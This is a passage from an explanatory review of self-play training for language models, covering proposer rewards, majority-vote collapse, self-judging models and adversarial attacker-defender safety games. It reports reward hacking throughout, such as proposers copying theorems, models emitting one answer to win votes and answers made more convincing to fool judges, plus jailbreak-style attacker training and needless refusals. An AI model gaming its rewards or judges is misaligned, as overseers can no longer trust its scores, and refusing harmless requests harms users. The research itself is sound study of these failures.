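For a model with two parameters, $g = (3, 4)$ and $g_{\text{ref}} = (4, 3)$ give a reward of 0.96. A problem with $g = (30, 40)$ gets the same reward, and one with $g = (3, -4)$ gets 0. In a test with one run per version, leaving out the division by the vectors' lengths lowered average scores by 2 to 3 points. Problems with a solve rate of 0 or 1 still get no reward for alignment.

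The main experiment repeated Absolute Zero's training on Qwen2.5-7B-Coder and changed only the proposer's reward. The references were 32 mathematics problems with worked solutions, which neither the proposer nor the solver saw. The table gives average accuracy in percent on three coding and five mathematics benchmarks, with the spread over three runs where available.

| Proposer's reward | Coding | Mathematics |
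|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.6 | 40.5 |
| None, only the solver trained | 55.0 | 48.0 |
| Absolute Zero's rule | 56.9 ± 0.7 | 47.7 ± 1.1 |
| Gradient alignment | 58.4 ± 0.2 | 50.4 ± 2.9 |

The gain of 1.5 points over Absolute Zero's rule in coding is fairly convincing. The larger gain in mathematics is less certain, because the runs varied by more than the difference between the methods. It is also not a pure case of transfer. *CompassPlay* treats mathematics as an unfamiliar subject because the solver trained only on code, but the 32 reference problems steered the choice of that code towards mathematics. The results also support Zhao and colleagues' finding that training the proposer with the difficulty rule adds little. Here it added 1.9 points in coding and nothing in mathematics, although the version without this training was run only once.

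A more direct way to measure usefulness is to train a copy of the solver on a group of new problems and see whether it improves. An earlier method, SOAR, does this, but it requires a lot of compute. In *CompassPlay*'s reconstruction, 20 steps of SOAR took 109 GPU hours, while 200 steps with gradient alignment took 95.

The proposer can also exploit gradient alignment. In a second experiment, *CompassPlay* used the 3,323 Lean targets from SGS but showed the proposer a theorem the solver had already proved, and used that proof as the reference. The easiest way to match a theorem's gradient is to repeat the theorem. By round 75, 96 percent of the eligible problems were close copies, many with only the names changed. Under the difficulty rule, the proportion of copies had fallen below 1 percent by round 40.

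*CompassPlay* therefore multiplies the reward by $1 - J$, where $J$ is the overlap in symbols between the new problem and the original. A problem with 90 percent overlap keeps a tenth of its reward. In a single run of each method, the corrected version solved as many targets as the difficulty rule had after 150 rounds and used 40 percent fewer GPU hours. The coding experiment did not need the correction because its proposer never saw the references.

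### Pictures and software bugs

Other designs extend the method to problems that don't fit in a single piece of text. *MM-Zero* (2026) trains models to reason about images, and adds a coder between the proposer and the solver. The proposer describes a visual idea and writes a question about it, the coder writes a program that draws the picture, and the solver answers from the picture. The paper reports gains on a wide range of image-reasoning benchmarks from training that used no existing images. A program can run and still draw a picture that doesn't match the question, so running the code checks less here than in Absolute Zero.

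In Meta's self-play SWE-RL, a model plants bugs in software and then repairs them. Undoing the planted change always restores the original program, so every problem has at least one solution.

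## Checking answers without human labels

Absolute Zero could train without an answer key because the Python interpreter supplied the answers. Most questions can't be answered by running a program, so developers have tried taking reference answers from documents or from a vote among the model's own attempts, or having the model judge answers itself. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) calls a reward external when it comes from something outside the model, such as a compiler, and intrinsic when it comes from the model's own outputs. Intrinsic rewards cover more kinds of questions, but a model can exploit them more easily during training.

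### Programs and proof checkers

Many problems are much easier to check than to solve. Finding a formula for an integral can be hard, for example, but a program can test a proposed formula by evaluating it at sampled points. The result does not depend on the model's confidence, and it stays equally reliable as the model improves. He and colleagues therefore expect external checks to support much longer training than intrinsic ones.

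Each check verifies only something narrow. Running a program on an input shows what it returned on that run. If the output depends on the clock or on the arbitrary order of a set, the next run may differ, which is why Absolute Zero ran every program twice. Passing a set of tests shows that a program works on those tests. A proof checker covers every case, but it doesn't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Bailey and colleagues had to remove many Lean problems that translation errors had made false. These checks also don't measure whether a problem is worth solving.

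### Answers taken from documents

A document can supply answers in subjects where no program can compute them. In *SPICE*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained a single model as both proposer and solver on 20,000 documents. As proposer, the model reads a passage, writes a question about it and extracts the answer from the text. As solver, it answers the question without seeing the passage, and a program compares the two answers. The questions are multiple choice or ask for a number, an expression or a short piece of text.

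Liu and colleagues designed SPICE to fix two weaknesses of methods such as R-Zero. First, when a model writes both the questions and the answer key from memory, its factual errors can build up from round to round. SPICE bases both on a document, which is supposed to prevent this. Second, the proposer in these methods has no information that the solver lacks, which makes it hard to keep writing new and difficult questions. SPICE therefore shows the document only to the proposer.

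The proposer's reward depends on the solve rate $s$ over eight attempts:

$$r = \exp\left(-\frac{\big(s(1-s) - 0.25\big)^2}{2 \cdot 0.01}\right).$$

The reward is 1 for a question that the solver answers correctly in four of eight attempts, 0.82 for two correct attempts, 0.37 for one, and 0.04 for none. R-Zero's reward also peaks at a rate of one half, but its rate measures agreement among the solver's answers, whereas the rate here measures their agreement with the document.

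The table gives average scores, in percent, on 11 mathematics and general reasoning benchmarks. Liu and colleagues ran all the methods themselves. In the fixed-proposer column, the much larger Qwen3-32B wrote the questions and only the solver trained.

| Starting model | Before training | R-Zero | Absolute Zero | Fixed proposer | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 35.8 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 43.0 | 44.9 |
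| Qwen3-8B-Base | 43.0 | 46.3 | 46.5 | 45.6 | 48.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 14.7 | 20.3 | 21.7 | 21.0 | 25.2 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 20.5 | 29.9 | 29.4 | 28.2 | 32.4 |

SPICE has the best average score for every model, but some of the individual scores look odd. On OctoThinker-8B, SPICE ties exactly with the best of the other methods on seven of the 11 benchmarks. On Qwen3-8B-Base, it matches Absolute Zero to the decimal on both AIME tests, even though each score is an average over 32 runs. This many exact ties would be unlikely by chance, so the results need independent replication.

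The documents account for only part of the gain. Qwen3-4B-Base reached 43.9 percent with the full method and 40.7 percent without the documents. Keeping the documents but using Absolute Zero's reward for the proposer also gave 40.7 percent, so the choice of reward mattered at least as much as the documents.

One of the paper's examples shows how the questions changed. The passage gives the diameters of the Sun and Moon and the Earth's distance from the Sun. Early in training, the proposer generated a question about the Moon's diameter. Later, it generated one about how far an alien planet is from its star. The star is the size of the Sun, and the planet's moon, 3,475 km wide and 374,000 km away, exactly covers it. The star is about 400 times as wide as the moon, so it must be about 400 times as far away, or roughly 150 million km. The answer key was the passage's figure for the Earth's distance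 from the Sun, 149.6 million km.

The passage establishes that figure, but not that it answers the question. If the proposer had mistakenly halved the moon's distance, the correct choice would have been another of the four options, 74.8 million km. Comparing the solver's answer with the passage would not have revealed the mistake. Undetected mistakes like this also affect the evidence that the proposer improved. When Liu and colleagues tested later proposers against a fixed solver, the solver's success rate fell from 55 to 35 percent. They attribute this to harder questions, but wrong answer keys would also lower the rate.

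According to *SearchMaster* (2026), *Search Self-play* picks a target answer from a fixed list, then has the proposer search for evidence and write a question that leads to that answer. The proposer's instructions call for a factual question that has a single answer and takes a set number of searches to solve. The fixed list limits what the questions can be about. A later method lets the proposer choose its own questions and rewards it based on the solver's success rate, but *SearchMaster* points out that this rate doesn't show whether a question needed a real search or just a quick lookup.

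*WIST* (2026) uses web material to build a tree of increasingly narrow topics for practice. Its prompt asks for one theorem, definition, example or algorithm at a time and forbids the model to invent names for theorems. These instructions may well reduce errors, but they don't check the output, so a model that can't distinguish real theorems from invented ones can still break the rule.

### When the most common answer is wrong

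If no document or program can supply the answer, training can use a vote. The model answers the same question several times, and training treats the most common answer as correct, as in R-Zero. Suppose a model writes 16 answers to a problem whose solution is 15. Ten of them are 12, four are 15, and the other two are different wrong numbers. The table compares GRPO's advantages under a true answer key and under the vote.

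| Answer | Count | Advantage with the true answer | Advantage with the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, wrong but most common | 10 | −0.58 | +0.77 |
| 15, correct | 4 | +1.73 | −1.29 |
| Other wrong answers | 2 | −0.58 | −1.29 |

With the vote, training makes the correct answer less probable and the common mistake more probable, which makes the same mistake more likely to win the next vote. He and colleagues work out how quickly this could go. Let $p$ be the probability of the winning answer and $\beta$ the weight of the KL penalty, measured from the current policy. If each update went all the way to the best policy for the current vote, the new probability $p'$ would satisfy

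$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\, \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, three updates would raise the wrong answer's probability from 62.5 percent to 82, 92 and then 97 percent, and lower the correct answer's probability from 25 percent to 12, 5 and then 2 percent. Actual updates are much smaller but go in the same direction. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) similarly finds that a majority-vote reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

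When the vote is right, the same process can train a model that solves a problem 60 percent of the time to solve it nearly every time, without access to the correct answer. He and colleagues call this sharpening, because it concentrates probability on the answer the model already gave most often. Its benefit depends on how often that answer is correct.

### Early gains, then collapse

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) tested majority-vote rewards on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics. At each training step, the model generated 32 answers to each of 16 problems. The problems came from existing datasets, so this was not self-play, but the reward was the same as for R-Zero's solver.

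In early results, the model's average accuracy on held-out competition problems roughly doubled at its peak with each of three training sets. With two of the sets, the peak matched that of training with the true answers. With the third, DAPO, a collection of about 17,400 problems, the peak was 75 percent of the final performance of training with the true answers.

The DAPO run peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. The vote-based reward suddenly rose while accuracy fell, and the model's probabilities moved sharply away from the original model's. After the collapse, the model wrote almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every problem. This earns full reward because 32 identical answers always win the vote. Training on the easier MATH problems led to a similar collapse after more than two passes through the data.

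The same failure occurs in other set-ups. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a model that reasoned correctly and then gave "0" as its final answer, apparently because "0" was easy to agree on. To prevent this, the method scores answers to the original question using the vote on a rephrased version, and vice versa. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested votes among 16 answers on several smaller models. Only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, another mathematics specialist, remained stable in long runs.

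Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to avoid the collapse:

- Stopping in time worked well, because accuracy peaked at about the same step on every test. Finding that step takes some true answers, but 1 percent of the DAPO problems was enough.
- They also let the original model vote once and kept its answers as a fixed key. Training was then much more stable and about as effective, which suggests that updating the votes had added little.
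- Finally, they trained only on the easiest third of the problems, which prevented the collapse for three full passes. Choosing the problems with the clearest majorities worked too, and requires no true answers.

A self-play loop can't easily adopt the last two remedies, because its proposer keeps writing new problems and gets more reward for those the solver is uncertain about. Liu and colleagues report in the SPICE paper that the accuracy of R-Zero's vote-based labels fell from 79 to 63 percent during training.

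### Which models can learn from agreement

To see whether better settings could prevent the collapse, He and colleagues tested majority voting and four rewards for confidence on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Every method improved the model at first and eventually made it worse. Voting caused a slow decline. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer produced very short answers, because each added word lowers that probability. Rewarding low uncertainty per word led to repetition, because a word becomes easy to predict once the model has repeated it several times. The most stable settings they found only postponed the collapse to about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the DAPO dataset.

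They then trained the model on each of 25 problems separately, rewarding it for confidence. In 22 cases, the model became more confident in its original answer, whether that answer was right or wrong. It switched from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

Whether and when training failed depended heavily on the model. With majority voting on DAPO, Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B had already learned from a reasoning model's solutions, and its rewards stayed more than 80 percent accurate throughout the run. This result seems to conflict with He and colleagues' claim that collapse is inevitable, although the model might have failed in a longer run.

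They turn the differences into a test for choosing models, which counts the training steps until fewer than 1 percent of the vote-based rewards are accurate. Across seven models, those that took more steps to reach that point also gained more from ordinary reinforcement learning with true answers. The test used less than a fifth as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) as training all seven in the ordinary way. However, seven models from three families are a small sample.

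When trained on 32 or 128 problems, the model stayed stable for 600 steps, but when trained on 512 or more, it learned to exploit the reward. A small set seems to require only minor changes to the model, which can settle on an answer to each problem without changing how it answers others. Majority voting may therefore be fairly safe for adapting a model to a short list of problems just before it answers them.

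Training on a model's votes can improve it even when the votes are wrong. He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems chosen because a wrong answer almost always won the vote, and its scores still rose on two other sets of competition problems. The model can't have improved by learning the correct answers to the training problems. They cite research suggesting that early gains of this kind come from learning the right output format. The evidence is still mixed, and *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) says it is unsettled when training without true answers works.

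### Filtering the problems before training

In Absolute Zero, Python supplies the answers and rejects faulty programs. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) separated these two roles in *Survive or Collapse* to find out which one keeps training stable. Their rejection step, which they call a data gate, admits a program to the training pool only if it runs successfully and gives the same output twice.

A single Qwen3-4B-Base model acted as both the proposer, which wrote short programs, and the solver, which predicted their outputs. The solver's reward was either grounded, meaning 1 for matching Python's output, or intrinsic, meaning the share of its 16 answers that agreed with the one being scored. In the example above, the intrinsic reward would be 10/16 for each answer of 12 and only 4/16 for each correct answer, so it again favours the common mistake. The proposer's reward was 1 minus the solve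 rate, with answers checked against Python's output in the grounded version and against the proposer's claimed output in the intrinsic version.

Pu and colleagues tested seven of the eight possible combinations. They repeated the tests in a tiny programming language with 15 operators, in which every valid program returns exactly one whole number. The table gives accuracy after training. Before training, the model scored about 14 percent in Python and 53 percent in the tiny language.

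| Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Gate | Python | Small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Grounded | On | 71 | 61 |
| Grounded | Intrinsic | On | 67 | 63 |
| Intrinsic | Intrinsic | On | 67 | 60 |
| Grounded | Grounded | Off | 0.2 | 50 |
| Intrinsic | Grounded | Off | 0.6 | 58 |
| Grounded | Intrinsic | Off | 0.2 | 38 |
| Intrinsic | Intrinsic | Off | 0.7 | 18 |

In Python, the gate determined whether the model learned or collapsed, regardless of the rewards. With an intrinsic solver and no gate, the model learned to give consistent but wrong answers. Within about 200 steps, its agreement reward was close to 1 and its true accuracy was close to 0. The same kind of failure occurred in the small language, so quirks of Python cannot be the only cause.

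A grounded solver trained on Python failed for another reason. Without the gate, the training pool filled up with programs whose output depended on random ordering, how decimals were displayed or side effects, so even a good prediction often counted as wrong. This can't happen in the small language, where the grounded solvers stayed near their starting accuracy. An uninformative reward explains why the Python solver stopped learning, but not why it ended up far below its starting accuracy. The proposer's reward may have made things worse, because Pu and colleagues give the maximum reward to a program that the solver never predicts correctly, whereas Absolute Zero gives it none.

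### Why a better-informed proposer sped up the collapse

The Python run with an intrinsic solver and no gate collapsed faster when the proposer's reward was grounded. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They explain that a grounded proposer concentrates on clean, well-structured programs, on which the solver's answers agree more easily. Since the solver is still rewarded only for agreement, grounding the proposer doesn't correct the solver's answers, and the solver becomes confidently wrong sooner.

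The evidence for this explanation is thin, since it comes from the speed of one pair of runs. In the small language, the grounded proposer did less damage, with a final accuracy of 38 percent compared with 18 percent. Elsewhere in the paper, Pu and colleagues argue that agreement is easiest on ambiguous programs, which is hard to reconcile with clean ones speeding up the collapse. Measuring agreement separately on clean and ambiguous programs during these runs would help settle whether the explanation is right.

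### A leaking gate

Pu and colleagues next let the gate admit a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the programs it should have rejected. For example, if 20 out of 100 programs fail the check and $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, about 4 of the failed programs enter the pool with the 80 that passed. Both rewards were intrinsic.

A small leak mainly affected the training signal. At $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the gap between the solver's agreement reward and its true accuracy on the training problems rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but its accuracy on the output prediction test fell only from 67.4 to 66.8 percent. Test accuracy was still 65.1 percent at $\varepsilon = 0.2$, but only 0.4 percent at $\varepsilon = 0.4$. Even then, an average over several kinds of test was slightly above its starting value, so a developer who watched only the average would have missed the collapse.

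Studies with a fixed set of problems found that training can tolerate a fair amount of error in the verifier. Pu and colleagues suggest that self-play is more fragile because bad problems also affect the proposer, which then writes more of them.

They also tried a strict gate for 150 steps followed by a 5 percent leak. After 500 total steps, accuracy was 48.1 percent, compared with 68.6 percent with the strict gate throughout. This is puzzling because the same leak did almost no harm when it was present from the start. Chance variation between runs may explain the difference.

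### Whether a strict gate is enough

The paper's main claim is that a strict gate is enough for stability. The Python results support this for the combinations tested, and the difference between 67 percent and less than 1 percent is too large to dismiss. The gains in the small language are less certain because the gated runs ended only 7 to 10 points above the starting accuracy, and with just 150 test problems, chance could easily move a score by 4 points.

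The stable intrinsic runs no longer used Python to check answers, but the gate still used it to select problems fit for training. Because the gate is an external check, these runs do not show that agreement can replace external checks.

The runs were also short, lasting at most 700 steps with eight problems for the solver at each step, or 5,600 problems counting repeats. The most stable run by He and colleagues covered roughly 68,000 problems, also counting repeats, before it collapsed. The gate may therefore delay the failure of an agreement reward without preventing it.

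Although training with the strict gate was stable, the solver stopped improving after about 440 steps. It improved quickly for about the first 160 steps, while the proposer supplied new problems, and then more slowly by revisiting old ones. By the end, fewer than 1 percent of the proposer's problems entered the pool. Loosening the gate did not help, and Pu and colleagues suggest adding outside problems from time to time.

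This kind of gate also cannot filter out useless problems. In Self-Guided Self-Play, for example, the cluttered "or" statements were valid but did not help the solver with its targets.

### A judge that accepts more wrong answers

Self-rewarding language models score their own answers without a vote. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) measured what such a judge rewards by giving it school mathematics problems from GSM8K, whose true answers are known. A program compared each final answer with the true one, but neither the judge nor the training process had access to the result. This hidden check distinguished better answers from those that only received higher scores from the judge.

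Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions and judged them without a reference answer. It was then trained with DPO to prefer the answers it had accepted to those it had rejected. Zhou calls this self-play, in the looser sense of the term. After two rounds, the judge accepted 94 percent of the model's answers to the 1,319 test problems, up from 72 percent before training. True accuracy went from 21 to 20 percent.

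As a control, Zhou replaced the judge's verdicts with the hidden check and changed nothing else. The pass rate stayed about the same and accuracy rose by 3 points, so the inflation came from the judge's reward and not from DPO.

The size of the problem depends on how often the model is wrong. Let $a$ be its accuracy, $f$ the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and $t$ the share of correct ones it accepts. The gap between the pass rate and the accuracy is then

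$$(1-a)\,f - a\,(1-t) \;\le\; 1-a.$$

A model with 20 percent accuracy can have a gap of up to 80 points, and the observed gap was 74. At 90 percent accuracy, the gap can't exceed 10 points, however bad the judge is.

Other judges also accepted more of the trained model's wrong answers. The table gives the percentage each judge accepted before and after training in one of the three runs.

| Judge | Before | After |
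|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model itself | 65 | 91 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57 | 77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48 | 57 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76 | 92 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma unanimously | 44 | 55 |

Other models shared the weakness that the Qwen model had found in itself, though the effect on Llama was much smaller and Gemma was a poor judge from the start. Using the three judges' unanimous verdict as the training reward did not solve the problem. The share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41 to 73 percent, and a judge not used in training also accepted more of them. Zhou argues that all such judges respond to how plausible an answer looks, so making a wrong answer more plausible can fool them all.

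### Making the judge answer first

Telling the judge to recompute the answer and reject anything doubtful did not help much, as it still accepted 72 percent of the wrong answers. Requiring it to write down its own answer before comparing reduced this to 1.2 percent, even though it could still see the answer it was judging. Zhou concludes that the judge could solve the problems all along but relied on the answer it was shown. Hiding that answer until the judge had finished its own worked about equally well.

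A judge that solves the problem independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so the share of wrong answers it accepts can't exceed its own error rate on those problems. When Zhou used such a judge for training, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. This prevented inflated scores, but the model's accuracy in mathematics stayed about the same.

The remedy looks especially strong here because the judge had an advantage over the solver that it would not have in most self-training. As a solver, the model had to answer in a short format without its normal step-by-step reasoning, which kept its accuracy near 20 percent. As a judge that solved the problems itself, the same model was right 93 percent of the time. In a separate test on programming problems, committing to an answer first helped an 8-billion-parameter judge but made a 1.7-billion-parameter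 judge worse, because most of the smaller model's own solutions were wrong.

Suppressing the reasoning also exaggerated the original problem. With normal reasoning, the gap on grade-school mathematics was only about 9 to 13 points. When Zhou repeated the full experiment with Gemma-3-12B, the pass rate became inflated in three of five runs. The work is a single-author preprint, and many of the follow-up tests used only 128 questions, so other groups need to repeat it.

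The programming test is the best evidence that the problem is not limited to suppressed reasoning. A small model reasoned normally and wrote 16 programs for each task, and Zhou kept one that the same model, acting as judge, had passed. As the number of programs to choose from grew from 1 to 16, the gap between the judge's pass rate and the share that passed hidden tests rose from 20 to 59 points. The selected programs were hardly better than the average one. Selection alone widened the gap, as the model was not trained during the test.

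Models can judge answers better when checking is simple. He and colleagues trained small models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and had each model verify its own solutions, which takes only a little arithmetic. Around step 200, the verdicts became less accurate as the model found ways to exploit them, but their accuracy then recovered, and the share of puzzles the model actually solved kept rising. Checking a longer argument can be harder, sometimes taking as much skill as writing it.

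Zhou's remedy works only when a program can compare final answers exactly. Two good essays on the same question can share almost no sentences, so a judge that writes its own essay first still has to decide whether the other one is good.

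## Adversarial games for safety and oversight

A judge that sees only an answer gets no help finding its flaws. Some self-play methods add a player that is rewarded for other players' mistakes. In safety training, this player writes requests meant to draw out harmful answers. In oversight, which means supervising work that people find hard to check, it may write a convincing wrong solution or argue for the opposite conclusion.

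### One model in both roles

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025; not the Liu who led SPIRAL and SPICE) introduced Self-RedTeam, named after red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses. A single model plays both attacker and defender. Each round starts from a seed, a short request taken from a public dataset. Half of the seeds are harmful requests, and the other half only look harmful. The attacker rewrites the seed to make it harder to tell whether it is harmful, while keeping its intent the same. The defender sees only the rewritten request and answers it. Both players reason before they write, and neither sees the other's reasoning.

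WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter classifier, then labels whether the request and the response were harmful and whether the response was a refusal. The defender gains or loses one amount based on whether its response was harmful and another based on whether it was right to refuse or answer. The attacker's score is the negative of the defender's. If both amounts are 1, the scores are as follows.

| Request | Response | Defender | Attacker |
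|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmless answer without a refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −2 | +2 |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |

The game includes harmless seeds so that a defender can't earn full reward by refusing everything. On an even mix of requests, such a defender averages 1 point, half of what it could earn. The attacker also loses reward if its rewrite makes a harmful request harmless or a harmless one harmful, and both players earn a little for following the required format. Like SPIRAL, Self-RedTeam compares each player's rewards only with others from the same role, which Liu and colleagues found particularly important for training one model on opposite goals.

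Winning requires an answer that the classifier labels safe, but a dull or mistaken reply to a harmless question scores as well as an excellent one. Self-play alone cut the 14-billion-parameter model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 36.9 to 21.0 percent. Liu and colleagues therefore mixed in ordinary fine-tuning on the original model's answers, which raised the win rate to 38.1 percent but lost some of the safety gain.

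### What the equilibrium promises

The theory behind Self-RedTeam applies the two-player guarantee to safety. The attacker's policy $\pi_A$ chooses a prompt $y_A$, the defender's policy $\pi_D$ chooses a response $y_D$, and the two compete over the reward $r$:

$$\min_{\pi_A} \max_{\pi_D}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(y_A, y_D)\big].$$

Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium the defender responds safely to every prompt. The defender's reward is −1 for an unsafe response and at least 0 for a safe one, including a plain refusal. If the defender responded unsafely to some prompt, the attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the defender's reward to −1. At an equilibrium the attacker must already be doing at least that well. But the defender could then raise its average reward to 0 or more by refusing every prompt, so the pair would not be at an equilibrium.

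"Safe" here means safe according to the reward model, and Liu and colleagues state that they do not prove training will reach an equilibrium. They also treat the rewards for format and faithful rewriting as limits on which policies are allowed, because these rewards break the zero-sum structure. The guarantee therefore covers only attackers that respect those limits, and real attackers have no reason to do so.

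The proof also assumes one fixed response per prompt, whereas language models usually choose among several at random. Suppose the defender's average reward at equilibrium is 0.2. On a prompt that the attacker never sends, the defender might give an unsafe response worth −1 30 percent of the time and a safe one worth 1 the rest of the time. Its average reward on that prompt would be 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. This is higher than 0.2, so the attacker has no reason to switch to that prompt, and the strategies remain in equilibrium despite the unsafe responses.

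Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, close this gap with a stricter concept, the subgame perfect equilibrium, which requires the defender to give the best possible response to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. Since the defender can always refuse safely, its best response is never unsafe. However, this stronger theorem also needs a stronger assumption, that the defender is already optimal on every prompt. In training, a defender learns from the prompts it encounters, so its safety on other prompts depends on how widely the attacker searches and how well the defender's training generalizes.

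### Fewer harmful answers

Liu and colleagues trained models that had already had safety training. The table gives percentages before and after Self-RedTeam. The first two columns are results on disguised requests from the WildJailbreak dataset, and the last is the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for response length.

| Model | Harmful requests that drew a harmful answer | Harmless requests answered | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
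|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.6 → 53.9 | 99.2 → 96.6 | 21.1 → 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4 → 48.9 | 99.2 → 97.9 | 33.4 → 34.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.2 → 37.2 | 99.2 → 96.9 | 36.9 → 38.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 → 21.4 | 98.4 → 93.6 | 24.7 → 21.4 |

The models became much safer and refused only slightly more harmless requests, but they still gave harmful answers to many disguised harmful requests. The paper's abstract reports improvements of up to 95 percent, and Llama's rate of harmful answers to undisguised requests fell by about that much, from 6.3 to 0.3 percent.

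Both the attacker and the defender benefited from training against an opponent that was also learning. A 14-billion-parameter defender trained on fixed requests gave harmful answers to 50.5 percent of disguised requests, compared with 37.2 percent for one trained through self-play with the same extra fine-tuning. An attacker trained against a frozen defender used a single tactic in 86 percent of its attacks, while in self-play no tactic accounted for more than 30 percent.

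The hidden reasoning step mattered mainly for Llama, which answered only 52.8 percent of the disguised harmless requests without it. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model did well with neither the reasoning step nor the extra fine-tuning. It gave harmful answers to 30.8 percent of the disguised requests, fewer than with the full method, and still answered 94.8 percent of the harmless ones.

Two groups with competing methods later tested the released 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Wen and colleagues scored its answers with Qwen3Guard, another safety classifier. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o. The table compares their percentages of harmful answers with the original percentages, which came from WildGuard. DAN is a collection of prompts people have written to get around safety training.

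| Judge | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 86.4 → 48.9 | 39.0 → 22.2 |
| Qwen3Guard | 70.1 → 44.2 | 32.7 → 32.3 |
| GPT-4o | 69.6 → 41.1 | 36.3 → 36.3 |

All three found a reduction of roughly 40 percent on WildJailbreak, which is good evidence because the rivals had no incentive to exaggerate the method's benefits. Neither rival found any real improvement on DAN. The released model may differ from the one in the final paper, or the judges may differ in what they count as a harmful answer to these prompts.

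Liu and colleagues also tested the models against attack programs not used in training. One program repeatedly rewrote requests in response to the target's answers, and its success rate against the 14-billion-parameter model fell from 21.8 to 10.8 percent. Attacks spread over several turns of conversation remained a serious problem, although their success rate fell from 76 to 66 percent for that model and from 88 to 80 percent for the 7-billion-parameter one.

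### Should the players share a brain?

Paulus and colleagues object to using the same parameters for both attacker and defender. They argue that a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted is necessarily unsafe as a defender. Training in one role can also change behavior in the other. For example, learning to refuse harmful requests can make the model refuse to write attacks. This differs from collusion because the attacker gains nothing by refusing.

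Self-RedTeam's results partly answer these objections. Its attacks stayed varied while its defence improved, so sharing parameters did not ruin either role, and training needs memory for only one model. The results do not resolve the first objection, since a user who found the right prompt might still get the deployed model to write attacks against other systems.

A second disagreement concerns the zero-sum reward. If the attacker gains whatever the defender loses, it can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a good refusal nor a good answer. Paulus and colleagues give the attacker a narrower goal in their method, AdvGame. For a harmful seed, the attacker's goal is an answer that complies, and the defender's goal is a safe alternative. For a harmless seed, the players swap goals. Gibberish helps neither player, so the attacker has to make one kind of request look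 like the other.

AdvGame uses two separate models as players and a judge that compares two responses instead of scoring each one. A moving average of each player's recent versions generates the training examples, so a sudden change in one player does not immediately disrupt the other. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers from Qwen2.5-7B on two test sets of disguised requests, as judged by GPT-4o.

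| Method | HarmBench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.6 | 69.6 |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 |
| AdvGame with scores and GRPO | 14.9 | 22.3 |
| Full AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 |
| Full AdvGame, attacker learns only the format | 5.1 | 16.6 |
| Full AdvGame, judge scores responses separately | 14.1 | 30.8 |
| Full AdvGame, no averaging of versions | 19.9 | 49.5 |

The method in the third row is closest to Self-RedTeam but uses separate players and the narrower attacker goal. These changes may explain its lead on WildJailbreak, but they helped little on HarmBench. Pairwise comparisons and averaging seem to have mattered more than separating the players. Training the attacker also helped mainly on WildJailbreak, which supplied the training seeds.

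The comparison is also uneven in compute. Paulus and colleagues allowed each run up to 48 hours on 16 H200 GPUs, or up to 768 GPU-hours. Liu and colleagues reported 2 to 4 hours on four H200s, or 8 to 16 GPU-hours.

General ability held up well in AdvGame. The Qwen model's score on MMLU stayed at 71.8 percent, and its score on Arena-Hard, where a model judges the answers, rose from 55.5 to 61.3. But the Llama model answered only 69.9 percent of the disguised harmless requests, down from 98.8 percent before training, so its safety came partly from needless refusals.

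### A balance between safety and refusal

MAGIC also separates the players, but keeps Self-RedTeam's opposite payoffs for safety. The starting model tends to refuse to write attacks, so Wen and colleagues first fine-tune the attacker on worked examples. They then train one player at a time while keeping the other fixed. Versions with parts removed show what the game contributes. All figures are percentages for Qwen2.5-7B, and Qwen3Guard scored all of them except AlpacaEval.

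| Version | Harmful answers to disguised requests | Disguised harmless requests answered | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70.1 | 99.2 | 33.7 |
| No attacker, plain requests only | 12.7 | 49.6 | 34.5 |
| Attacker frozen | 12.7 | 91.6 | 23.5 |
| Attacker without the worked examples | 8.0 | 87.6 | 28.2 |
| Full MAGIC | 19.8 | 96.8 | 33.2 |

Full MAGIC gave more harmful answers than any of the reduced versions, but it refused far fewer harmless requests and kept its general ability. Training against an attacker that disguises both harmless and harmful requests apparently teaches the defender to judge requests by their substance rather than their appearance. The full version is valuable for its better balance between safety and usefulness.

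### A quiet game can hide a weak attacker

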